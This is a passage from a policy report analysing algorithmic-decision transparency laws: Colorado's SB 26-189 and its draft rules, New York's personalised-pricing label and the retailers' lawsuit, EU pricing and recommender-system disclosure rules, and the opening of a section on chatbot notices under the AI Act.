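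At the second lender, employees have accepted the software's recommendation every time. The rules do not require a reviewer to disagree with the software, so this record alone does not determine what the lender owes the florist. If the employees may not change the result, or see only the score, the lender fails at least one condition and owes her all three duties, but it owes her none if they read every file and honestly agree.

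These possibilities are easier to tell apart when there are more files. Suppose that careful reviewers would disagree with the software in 1% of cases, independently of one another. The chance of no disagreement in 100 files is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a record without disagreements would mean little. In 1,000 files, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000. An investigator who found such a record would have good reason to ask how long each review took and what the employees had on their screens.

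The florist has none of this information. If the second lender wrongly concludes that its employees count as human involvement, it sends her no notice, and she has no reason to suspect that she was owed one. The agency can investigate complaints and audit companies, but a person who does not know that software scored her is unlikely to complain.

Dropping the opt-out is reasonable when a competent person already makes the decision, because the florist would gain little by opting out. The case for dropping the notice and the explanation is weaker. A wrong sales figure can lead to a bad decision whether a careful loan officer or a program makes it, and the florist needs to know about the score to correct the error. Article 22 of the GDPR has a similar gap. Colorado's new law, which takes effect on the same day as California's duties, has a broader test.

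## Colorado: from preventing discrimination to explaining outcomes

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a company to explain an unfavourable decision, without waiting for a request, if the software's output had more than a trivial influence on it. Review by a trained employee does not by itself remove the company's duties, although it can in California. The act replaces a more ambitious 2024 law that would have required companies to look for discrimination in their software and prevent it.

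### How the first act failed

The 2024 act, SB 24-205, was the first comprehensive state AI law to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). This duty was to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact that result from using AI. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and write an annual impact assessment of each system.

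Legislators first set the act's start date at 1 February 2026, then postponed it to 30 June. In March 2026, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) proposed repealing and replacing the act. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the act in April. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*. The lawsuit may have sped up the repeal, but it cannot have prompted it, because the work group had already proposed it.

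Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement was still suspended in October. The version of the new bill that the Senate amended on 6 May repeals the 2024 act only on 1 January 2027, six months after that act was due to start. Without the suspension, companies might have had to follow the 2024 act in the meantime.

The law firm Davis Polk lists the main casualties of the rewrite: the duty of care, risk-management programmes, impact assessments and detailed consumer disclosures.

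| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Required | Dropped |
| Notice of use | Required | Required |
| Principal reasons for an unfavourable decision | Required by the statute | Not in the statute; the draft rules add them |
| Correction of wrong data | Required | Required |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

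Under the new act, courts hearing lawsuits under Colorado's existing discrimination laws must now divide responsibility between developer and deployer according to their fault. The act also prevents either company from using a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination onto the other. But companies no longer have to check whether their software disadvantages a group. Someone has to suspect discrimination and sue, and a letter about one refusal rarely gives them grounds to do so.

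### Pressure from Washington

President Trump singled out the 2024 act in his executive order of 11 December 2025. According to the order, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results to avoid treating groups differently. Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules, and told the Commerce Department to flag laws that compel companies to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment. Retailers have raised the same First Amendment objection to a New York law on personalised prices.

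An executive order cannot repeal a state law. On 20 November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan still expected Colorado's and California's duties to begin on 1 January. Other states have also continued to regulate AI. Connecticut's act began to apply on 1 October, according to Mills, and requires employers to disclose in layoff notices whether the layoffs involved AI.

SB 26-189 is probably harder to challenge than the law it replaced. The order objected that the original law would make companies change what their models produce. SB 26-189 requires companies to describe that output but not to change it. A challenger would have to argue against the disclosure requirements themselves, and American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s.

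### The duties in order

The act covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, financial services, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. It also covers worse prices or terms if they are likely to limit someone's access to one of these. Zweifel-Keegan points out that, unlike California's rules, the act has no revenue threshold and applies to nonprofits. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as the Senate amended it eight days before the signing, excludes advertising, search, content moderation and fraud prevention. It also treats insurers that are subject to a separate Colorado law on insurance algorithms as compliant.

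**Notice.** Before using the system, the company must tell people that it will do so and how they can find out more. A prominent public notice, such as a link near an application form, is enough. California requires a description of the system at this stage, but Colorado requires that detail only after a decision has gone against the person.

**Disclosure.** Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the company must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain the person's rights and how to request both the system's name, version and developer and the types and sources of data it used. A lender can include all this in its federal adverse action notice.

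People can correct factual errors in the data, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The attorney general's draft rules of 11 August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, would make correction easier when, as is common, the company got the data from someone else and has no documents to support it. The person's own statement would then be enough to establish that the data is wrong. This would help people whose files contain somebody else's debts, since it is hard to prove that you never owed money.

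**Human review.** The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and have access to the main factors behind the output. They must consider relevant primary evidence and may not default to the system's result. The company must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", but under the draft rules it has to prove that a review would be unreasonable. Under the same rules, a review is presumed reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need.

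The draft also requires the company to acknowledge a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. The consumer lenders' association AFSA (2026) welcomed time limits that match California's.

Two of the draft's examples show how much the quality of a review could vary. In the first, a property manager refuses to renew a lease because of rule violations on the tenant's record. An investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them, but the software did not have that information. Running it again would not help, so the reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence. In the second, a shop refuses a customer a store card, and the reviewer only has to confirm that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the minimum. This is hard to reconcile with the act, which requires reviewers to consider primary evidence. A customer whose credit report contains an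 error would get a "meaningful" review in which nobody looked at the report, and would have to use the right to correction instead.

**Enforcement.** Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the act creates no new right for individuals to sue. A company gets 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Companies lose this grace period in 2030. The amended bill gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the financial year to June 2027, on the assumption that it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. The act will be in force for only half of that year, but the sum is still very little for supervising all the landlords, lenders and employers in the state that use software to score people.

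### How much influence is enough?

All of this depends on whether the system "materially influenced" the decision. The act's definition requires the output to be more than a de minimis (trivial) factor and to affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law suggested two ways of applying this definition and asked the public which was better.

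Both versions contain the same presumption. The department would assume that an output materially influenced a decision if:

1. it was about the person concerned, such as a score or a recommendation;
2. the decision-maker saw it before or while deciding, or used it to screen the information they saw; and
3. it was consistent with the outcome.

The two versions differ on how a company can rebut the presumption. Under the first, a factor is de minimis only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". A company could show, for instance, that its employee had recorded a judgment before seeing the output. Under the second, a factor can be de minimis if other, independent factors played a significantly larger role. The company would have a stronger case if it showed that an employee with authority and knowledge of the subject had analysed substantial other information that supported the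 outcome.

Suppose the careful lender from the California example, whose loan officers read every file and overrule the software in about 6% of cases, did business in Denver. An officer sees a low score, studies the applicant's bank records and refuses the loan. Under the first version, the lender would probably owe an explanation, because the officer knew the score before forming a view. The lender could avoid this by hiding the score until the officer had recorded a decision. Under the second version, the officer's analysis of the bank records could rebut the presumption, and the applicant would then get no disclosure under the act.

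So the second version brings Colorado close to California's test of human involvement. Much of the industry wanted this. The technology association CCIA (2026) complained in July that Colorado's threshold was much lower than California's. The securities industry group SIFMA (2026) asked for a human-involvement standard and supported a stronger form of the second definition.

The department chose the second version in its revised draft of 6 October, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's comments on that draft (Crenshaw, 2026). The Chamber welcomed the choice but objects to the presumption, arguing that it confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same result as the software still triggers the presumption, so a company has to defend itself more often as its software improves. At the Denver lender, the presumption could apply to 94% of decisions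 even if the officers had decided independently every time.

The Chamber is right that agreement doesn't prove influence, but a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and the lender has all of it. The applicant doesn't know what the officer read or in what order. Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to reconstruct the officer's reasoning in each disputed case. The choice between the two versions matters more, because it determines what evidence is enough to rebut the presumption. With the second version, Colorado has given up much of what made its test broader than California's, though a company that keeps no record of its reviews will still find the presumption hard to rebut.

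### A deposit based on a score of 82

The August draft requires companies to give the principal reasons for an unfavourable outcome "with specificity". A reference to internal standards is too vague, but "credit score and length of employment" is acceptable. If a reason rests on an inference, the company must identify both the inference and the data behind it. In the draft's example, an employer rejects an applicant because of their socioeconomic status, which it inferred from their job history and where they live. The employer would have to put that in writing, which might make it reconsider the inference.

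In another example, a landlord charges a tenant two months' rent as a deposit instead of one because software used the tenant's rental history and credit score to assign a risk score of 82 out of 100 for future property damage. The draft would similarly require the landlord to disclose the risk score, what it predicts and the data behind it.

With some invented details, such as a monthly rent of $1,600, the letter might read:

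> We have approved your application for Apartment 4, but set your deposit at $3,200 instead of $1,600. The main reason is that an automated system gave you a risk score of 82 out of 100 for future property damage, based on your rental history and credit score. An employee reviewed the score before setting the deposit.

The landlord's letter would also have to explain how to request more information, correct the data and ask for a human review. The draft's example does not address whether the tenant's terms count as an adverse outcome. Under the act, worse terms count only if they are likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access, compared with what similar people are offered. An extra $1,600 could easily prevent a low-paid tenant from renting the apartment. This would be harder to argue for a tenant with a high salary, who might not be entitled to the letter at all.

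If the tenant asks for more information, the landlord must name every source of the data, including the original source if the landlord bought the data from a middleman. Suppose the sources are a tenant-screening company and a former landlord, and the tenant's data include a $2,000 damage claim that belongs to a previous occupant. The tenant cannot demand a different score, because scores are not correctable, but can have the claim removed and ask for reconsideration. The landlord must then repeat the decision with the correct data and, under the draft, suspend the higher deposit "where possible" until that is done. If the new score is 35, it no longer justifies the higher deposit.

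The tenant still doesn't learn the cutoff score. If the landlord doubles the deposit for any score above 80, the tenant missed the lower deposit by two points, and paying off a credit card might have been enough to get it. If the cutoff is 50, paying off the card probably wouldn't have been enough. The draft requires companies to reveal factors that lead to an automatic denial, such as a credit score of 580, but a higher deposit is not a denial. The draft also doesn't require a counterfactual explanation or a statement of how much each factor counted. Companies may tell people how their results compare with others', but they don't have to.

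The draft requires companies to explain the data behind any score that was a principal reason for a decision, including a credit score that feeds into another score. Yet the draft's own example names the credit score without explaining the data behind it. Regulation B, the federal lending rule, is stricter here because it does not let a lender give a failing score as the only reason for a refusal.

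### Does the draft ban models that nobody can explain?

Two provisions in the August draft go further than anything in California's rules. A deployer "does not comply" with the disclosure duty if it cannot explain how the system materially influenced the decision or how it used the person's data, or if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons. The CFPB took a similar position on loan refusals in its 2022 circular, which it withdrew in 2025. Colorado's draft would make this a binding rule and extend it to housing, jobs and the other fields the act covers.

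The provisions do not ban any model outright, but in practice a lender or landlord could not lawfully use one to score applicants if it had no way of finding out why the model scored someone badly. It will refuse some applicants, and it needs an explanation for those decisions. A company could still use a model it cannot explain to filter fraud, which the act does not cover, or to approve people without ever turning anyone down.

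The tenant's letter sets a low standard for explanations. It names two inputs and one output, so a landlord could write it about even the most opaque neural network, as long as the network used only rental history and a credit score. The standard is harder to meet when a model uses more inputs. With 400, the landlord would have to identify the few that mattered for this tenant, probably with a post-hoc explanation method. The draft requires accuracy but includes no test for it, so if post-hoc methods disagree, the landlord has no guidance on which to use.

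The rule is probably aimed more at companies that don't understand their systems' outputs than at companies that use complex models. A company with a complex model would have a good argument that it complies if it applied a post-hoc method and checked the results against the model, but a company that receives only a number from its software supplier would not. The act tries to prevent the second situation by requiring developers to supply the information deployers need for their disclosures. The draft adds that a developer "should" include instructions for working out the primary factors behind an output, "as appropriate". This wording is rather weak, since deployers cannot do without those instructions. The law firm Seyfarth warns that the rules may require much more compliance infrastructure than the statutes alone suggest.

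A deployer can also avoid giving a full explanation by withholding trade secrets, as long as it tells the consumer that it has done so. A company can therefore comply while keeping part of its reasons secret, but only if it knows what those reasons are. The consumer would at least learn that something was missing, which California's rules do not clearly guarantee. But they would still need the attorney general to find out whether the secret was genuine, because Colorado has no equivalent of the EU procedure in which an authority or court examines the disputed information.

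The provisions could also face a challenge over the attorney general's powers. The 2024 act expressly required principal reasons. The 2026 act mentions only a description of the decision and of the system's role, and companies could argue that legislators removed the reasons on purpose. The attorney general has a decent answer, because the act instructs him to clarify what the disclosures contain so that people receive "meaningful and understandable information about consequential decisions", and a letter without reasons seems unlikely to achieve that. The dispute over the GDPR's right to an explanation raised a similar problem, and the court gave more weight to the law's purpose than to what the drafters had left out.

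### What business and consumer groups want changed

The Chamber's October comments concentrate on three other parts of the draft.

The Chamber wants companies to disclose categories of data sources, such as "public records", instead of names. The act requires "types, categories, and sources" of data, and the Chamber argues that the categories would be unnecessary if companies had to name every source. This argument is weak because a category of data, such as "credit score", doesn't identify the agency that supplied it. A tenant also needs the source's name to correct an error where it began. The Chamber has a better point about suppliers' data. According to Crenshaw, the October draft presumes that a deployer knows where its suppliers got their data, and a small landlord may well not know.

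The second objection, which Crenshaw raises, is that people could use the scores to work out how a company's model operates, and that this would help competitors and fraudsters. The risk is real for simple models. If a model just adds up 20 weighted factors, 21 applicants with sufficiently different data could pool their scores and calculate every weight. But they would need to organise, and the method would fail on a model in which the factors interact. A single tenant's score of 82 reveals almost nothing about the model. Federal law makes companies disclose credit scores after a refusal, and the scores are still useful.

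The complaint about timing is the strongest of the three. The rules would take effect on 1 January 2027, probably within weeks of their adoption. The Chamber wants at least twelve months and an analysis of the costs. The department has replied that the attorney general will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but as the Chamber points out, this statement does not bind him. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that banks and technology companies made similar complaints about the timetable at the time of the hearing. The 60-day grace period offers some protection, since a company with a fixable fault would have until early March even if the attorney general wrote to it on 1 January, but it would not give a software supplier time to rebuild a model. The attorney general could phase in the details of the rules, but he cannot postpone duties in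 the act itself.

Consumer groups, by contrast, want the department to close loopholes in the act. EPIC (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, asked for this in July, together with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. After the draft rules came out, the three groups called them a positive step but objected to provisions that deployers could use to avoid responsibility. EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams repeated this position at the public hearing on 26 October, according to EPIC. The revised test for material influence gives some support to their concern. The companies best able to document a careful review will often be large ones with good lawyers, and their applicants could lose the explanation, the right to correction and the review.

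The October revision made concessions to both sides. It adopted the test that industry preferred and recognised fixed cut-offs that a company applies consistently as evidence against material influence. It also added a duty that companies dislike. If a third party holds the relevant data, the deployer must tell the person within 15 days who the third party is and how to exercise their rights with it.

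The attorney general had apparently not adopted final rules by early December, although the act requires him to do so by 1 January. It is not entirely clear what happens if he is late. Davis Polk writes that the act takes effect on that date provided he finishes the rules in time, but the bill as the Senate amended it on 6 May contains no such condition. If the signed act has none either, companies will owe the basic disclosure from 1 January even without the rules, but nothing in the act would then expressly require a landlord to mention the 82.

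## Personalised prices and feeds: disclosing that an algorithm chose

Since 10 November 2025, New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act has required most businesses that use a New Yorker's personal data to set her price to display this notice beside it: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The requirement applies even to everyday purchases such as shampoo and takeaway food, whereas Colorado's act covers worse prices only if they are likely to limit access to something important, such as housing or insurance. New York's act does not require businesses to give reasons for the price, and it gives shoppers no right to correct their data or obtain a review.

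### Eleven words beside the price

The label must appear in the same medium as the price, on or near it and at the same time, according to the act's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws. A line in a privacy policy is therefore not enough. The act defines an algorithm as an automated process that follows a set of rules, which covers simple rules such as "add 5% for owners of expensive phones" as well as neural networks.

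The duty to disclose depends on whether the business used data about the particular consumer. A shop must disclose that it charged a customer more for an umbrella because of her phone's location, but not that it raised the price for everyone on a rainy day. In *Your Data, Your Price*, Proskauer gives a food delivery app as an example and expects the law to affect loyalty programmes too.

The act exempts insurers and other regulated financial firms, and some transport and delivery services that use location to price a trip, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025). Only the state attorney general can enforce it. BCLP's *New York’s sweeping algorithmic pricing reforms* gives the penalty as $1,000 per violation and notes that the state does not have to prove harm. If a court counted each display of an unlabelled price as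 a violation, a retailer that showed 10,000 shoppers one such price each could owe $10 million.

The wording is the same whether the data raised or lowered the price. A shop that sends a lapsed customer a 20% discount must show the same capitalised notice as one that charges her 20% extra because she lives in a rich district.

### The retailers' lawsuit

The National Retail Federation, a US trade association, sued on 2 July 2025, days before the act was due to take effect. It argued that algorithmic pricing saves customers money and that the state was compelling retailers to speak, according to Law360's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025). New York held off enforcement until the court ruled, as Loeb & Loeb's *Now Enforceable in New York* explains.

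The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to censor it. Courts normally review compelled speech strictly, but they are more lenient when the government requires advertisers to disclose facts. The leading case, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), concerned an Ohio lawyer who told women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state can make an advertiser disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of its service. The requirement must be reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

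The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, has since applied this test even where there was no deception. It upheld Vermont's labelling rule for products containing mercury and New York City's calorie-count rule for chain restaurants. If *Zauderer* does not apply, the state usually has to meet the test for restrictions on advertising, which requires it to show that the measure directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Under that test, New York would need evidence about personalised prices, not only a sensible reason for telling people about them.

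Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the suit on 8 October 2025. He found that the label reasonably serves the state's interest in ensuring that consumers understand how businesses set prices (Dabo, 2025, *Court rejects retailers’ bid to block New York surveillance pricing law*).

In *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026), a summary of its appeal brief, the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF) calls the label "ominous" and argues that Rakoff applied the wrong test and ignored New York's failure to show any public harm. On the other side, the privacy group EPIC (2026) describes the practice, which critics call surveillance pricing, as using personal data to find the most each person would pay.

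The label is clearly factual, because the act requires it only when it is true. It is less clear whether the label is uncontroversial. Customers may dislike it, but they may also dislike calorie counts, and the Second Circuit allowed a requirement to display those. The retailers have a stronger argument that shoppers could read the label as a warning that they are paying more, even when they are getting a discount. But a shop can add its own sentence, such as "This is 10% below our normal price", and has good reason to do so if it is offering a discount.

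A Second Circuit ruling in another case probably helps New York. In August 2026 the court struck down a New York City law that made delivery apps give restaurants their customers' names, addresses and orders. According to Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps’ data unconstitutional* (2026), the judges objected that the apps had to disclose information about customers, not just about their own services. A pricing label, by contrast, describes the seller's own price. The court had apparently not decided the retailers' appeal by early December 2026.

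### The European notice

The EU adopted a similar rule in 2019, and it has applied since May 2022. Article 6(1)(ea) of the Consumer Rights Directive requires traders to tell consumers when a price was "personalised on the basis of automated decision-making". According to a recital, sellers may use profiling to assess a person's purchasing power, and buyers should be able to take the risk into account. The recital excludes prices that only follow demand.

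The rule applies to contracts made at a distance, such as online purchases, or away from the trader's premises. The directive excludes several sectors, including financial services and most aspects of passenger transport, so an airline ticket does not need this notice. Other EU law partly fills these gaps. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, the general directive on unfair commercial practices requires traders to give clear and meaningful information about personalised pricing.

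Suppose an online shop offers a woman running shoes for €140 and offers her neighbour the same pair for €119. The shop's software set both prices based on the two women's browsing and purchases.

| | New York's label | The EU's notice |
|---|---|---|
| When she sees it | With every display of the price | Before the contract binds her |
| Did software set the price for her? | Yes | Yes |
| Did it use her personal data? | Yes | Only by implication |
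| Which data? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Is she paying more than others? | Not stated | Not stated |
| What would change the price? | Not stated | Not stated |

She could respond to either notice by comparing shops, or by opening the page in a private browser window to see whether the price changes. Both are useful, but knowing that the neighbour's price was 119 would help her more. The New York label is better timed because she sees it while she is still comparing prices, whereas the European notice may appear at the checkout, after she has chosen.

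She might get more from the GDPR, but only if the price counts as an automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The data protection authorities' guidelines give the example of a price so high that it effectively prevents someone from buying a product. An extra €21 for shoes would almost certainly not qualify, so she could ask for her data but probably could not demand the kind of explanation that CK won.

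Regulators can sometimes negotiate for more disclosure than the law requires. European consumer authorities found that the dating app Tinder had personalised the prices of its premium services without telling users. In March 2024 the European Commission announced that Tinder would tell users that it personalises discounts by automated means and why, for example because they had shown no interest in paying the standard rate. The directive does not require companies to give the reason, which is the part users can act on, since they now know that waiting may bring a discount.

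### What the FTC found

In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies to provide information about the pricing tools they sell or advise on. In January 2025 its staff published initial findings based on documents from six of them, including Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey and the pricing software firm Revionics. These companies had at least 250 clients, ranging from grocers to clothing shops. Their tools could use a person's precise location, browsing history, mouse movements and items left in an online basket.

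The findings are good evidence that companies can buy the means to personalise prices, but much weaker evidence of how many do. The staff used hypothetical examples because of confidentiality rules, and did not measure how often two people paid different prices for the same thing or how large the differences were. Two of the five commissioners objected to publishing early results days before a change of administration.

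In one of the hypothetical examples, software identifies a shopper as a new parent, and the shop puts more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of her search results. The shop has used personal data to get her to spend more, but New York's label would probably not apply. The label rule covers prices, not which products a shop shows, and every parent may pay the same price for each thermometer.

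Randomised price tests also don't require the label. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and its partners found that the grocery delivery service Instacart had shown shoppers prices that differed by up to 23% for the same item in the same shop. Instacart said the differences came from randomised tests that used no personal data. If so, no shopper was entitled to the disclosure, although an algorithm caused some to pay more than others.

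### From labels to bans

Several state legislatures went beyond disclosure in 2026 and banned some pricing based on personal data. Maryland and Connecticut had passed bans by June, according to *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data* (Godoy, 2026). New Jersey followed in July with a ban for groceries. MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026) reports that it covers data that shops collect online or through sensors, cameras and biometric monitoring. New Jersey also stopped shops from installing new electronic shelf labels for a year, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026).

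New York's legislators passed a much wider ban, the One Fair Price Act, on 4 June. It would prohibit prices based on data traceable to a person or device, such as income, browsing history or real-time location. Businesses could keep loyalty programmes and discounts for groups such as teachers and older people, but they would have to disclose when an algorithm makes a price fluctuate. The bill needs the governor's signature. In November New York City's council approved its own ban, the second by a US city, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*. In August a Californian legislator was still trying to get a bill passed, according to CBS News' *California lawmaker pushes to ban AI-powered surveillance pricing before legislative deadline* (2026).

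Supporters of a ban see personalised prices as one result of a larger problem. Schwartz (2026), in *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, calls them a "bitter fruit" of companies' harvesting of personal data. A label doesn't stop companies from collecting that data, and it is of little use to shoppers who have only one supermarket nearby or who find the same label in every shop.

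The retailers' claim that personalised prices save people money is true in some markets and false in others. Suppose a jacket costs a shop $40 to supply, and half its customers would pay up to $100 and the other half up to $60. If the shop has to set a single price, it makes $60 from every two customers by charging $100, because only one of them buys, and $40 by charging $60, because both do. So it charges $100, and the customers who would pay only $60 go without. Personalised pricing lets the shop sell to them for $60, and a ban would prevent those sales.

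Suppose the jacket costs only $10 to supply. At a single price of $100, the shop makes a profit of $90 per pair of customers. At $60 it makes $100, so it charges everyone $60. If it can personalise prices, the first customer pays $100, and a ban on doing so would save her $40. She is not necessarily the richer of the two, because people also pay more when their need is urgent, as a parent might for a thermometer when a child has a fever at midnight.

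Nobody has shown which of these cases is more common, and the FTC's findings do not help. This uncertainty weakens the confident claims on both sides and is a reason to keep exceptions for discounts, as the New York bill does. But those exceptions could make the ban ineffective, because a shop could raise every list price to $100 and send $40 loyalty coupons to the customers its model picks out. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports told Godoy that the bill improves on Maryland's and Connecticut's but still has flaws.

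Bans may also face First Amendment claims. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, expects the issue to arise for laws on personalised pricing. A state can more easily defend a ban than a disclosure requirement as a rule about conduct, since charging someone a price is mainly conduct rather than speech. A ban might therefore be safer in court, even though it restricts retailers more.

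### The EU's proposal protects fewer people

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 13 would restrict personalised prices without banning them. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the article would prohibit prices based on profiling that are reasonably likely to cause harm, but only if the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor or a vulnerable person. Traders would not have to process extra data to find out.

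The knowledge requirement is harder to apply when an algorithm raises prices for vulnerable people without labelling them as vulnerable. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) mentions marketing profiles with labels such as "fragile senior". A shop that buys this label and charges people with it more would have trouble denying what it knew. But a model might find, without any label, that people who scroll slowly accept higher prices. The shop could then charge many of the same people more and truthfully say that it did not know they were vulnerable.

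BEUC supports the proposal as a whole in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), although it had asked the EU to prevent pricing based on tracking or profiling, with exceptions. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a privacy think tank, argued in May that the EU already has a mature framework for protecting vulnerable people and that another law would add fragmentation. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether the proposal protects people well enough against personalised prices.

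The most informative disclosure in the package is for tickets to sports and cultural events. Sellers that use dynamic pricing and a virtual queue would have to show the current price in real time and the highest price it could reach, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026). Fans could use those two numbers to decide whether to keep waiting. New York's label and the existing EU notice include no number except the price itself.

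In large cross-border cases, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force.

### Why am I seeing this video?

The parent who sees expensive thermometers first would have a little more protection in the EU, where online marketplaces must disclose the main parameters that determine their search rankings. The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies a similar requirement to recommender systems, the software that selects and orders what people see on a platform.

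Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must identify the most significant criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways to order the feed, it must let people switch between them easily from the feed itself. Article 38 also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling.

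TikTok publicly lists three groups of factors behind its main feed: a user's interactions (what they like, share, comment on, watch to the end or skip); information about the video, such as sounds and hashtags; and information about the user, such as language, location and device. It says that interactions, including time spent watching, generally carry more weight for most people. Users in the EU can turn off personalisation and see videos popular in their area and around the world instead.

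This system description doesn't explain why a user was shown a particular video. It also gives no weights, which can matter more than the list. For example, Twitter, now X, published part of its ranking code in 2023. The software predicted how likely a user was to react to a post in various ways, multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5.

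If a user has a 20% chance of liking a joke and a 1% chance of replying to it, the joke scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.01, or 0.235, counting only these two reactions. A political insult that she has a 5% chance of liking and a 6% chance of replying to scores 0.835, so it ranks above the joke. "We consider likes and replies" would be an accurate list of parameters, but it would not tell a reader that a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, which favours posts that start quarrels. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the relative importance of the parameters, but not to publish the weights.

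The option in Article 38, a feed without profiling, requires less understanding from users, and it has produced the clearest enforcement decision. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram made this feed hard to find and switched users back to the profiled one. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice easy to reach and to respect it when users reopened the app. Meta faced a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million, and said it would appeal. The court treated the constant switching back as manipulative design, which the DSA also prohibits. A platform can therefore publish a good description of its algorithm and still break the law by making the alternative hard to keep using.

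In June 2025, the European Commission accepted binding commitments from the shopping platform AliExpress that included clearer information about its recommender systems. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned other duties, including those related to X's advertising archive and paid blue ticks.

### Why the US has no general rule for feeds

The Filter Bubble Transparency Act, which US senators have introduced several times since 2019, would have required large platforms to tell users about algorithms that rely on their personal data and to offer a version of the platform without them. Its requirements resemble Articles 27 and 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act, but Congress never passed it. Some states have instead restricted personalised feeds for minors.

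A general law would also face a stronger First Amendment challenge than a pricing label does. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. The majority left open whether this holds for a feed that responds only to users' behaviour, as much of TikTok's feed does.

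If a feed is expression, whether a disclosure rule is constitutional depends heavily on what the platform has to disclose. A list of the data it uses looks like the factual information that *Zauderer* allows. Having to give reasons for each factor's importance, as in Article 27, is closer to making an editor justify the front page. Courts already disagree about similar laws on content moderation. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked California from making platforms report how they define and treat categories such as hate speech, because it saw those reports as opinions on contested subjects. In August 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld that state's law requiring social media companies to disclose details of their moderation policies, according to Law360's *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law*.

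## Chatbots: telling people they are talking to a machine

A chatbot notice tells people that they are talking to software. Like New York's price label, which tells shoppers that an algorithm was involved, it discloses little else. The EU has required this notice since 2 August 2026 under Article 50 of the AI Act, and some US states have their own versions of the requirement.

The notice does not explain the chatbot's answers. Suppose a customer asks a phone company's chatbot whether she can leave her contract early, and it answers that she would owe €180. A line above the chat reads "You are interacting with an AI system." That gives her a reason to check the answer with an employee. It doesn't tell her which version of the contract the chatbot used or whether the company instructed it to discourage cancellations, and Article 50 gives her no right to ask. CK could demand an explanation because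 software had refused her a contract, but an answer about a fee is usually not a decision under the GDPR.

### What Article 50 requires of a chatbot

The provider, which is the company that develops the chatbot or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people know by the start of the conversation that they are dealing with AI. This duty applies to a shop that builds a chatbot and runs it under its own name. A shop that only licenses a finished chatbot is exempt because it is a deployer.

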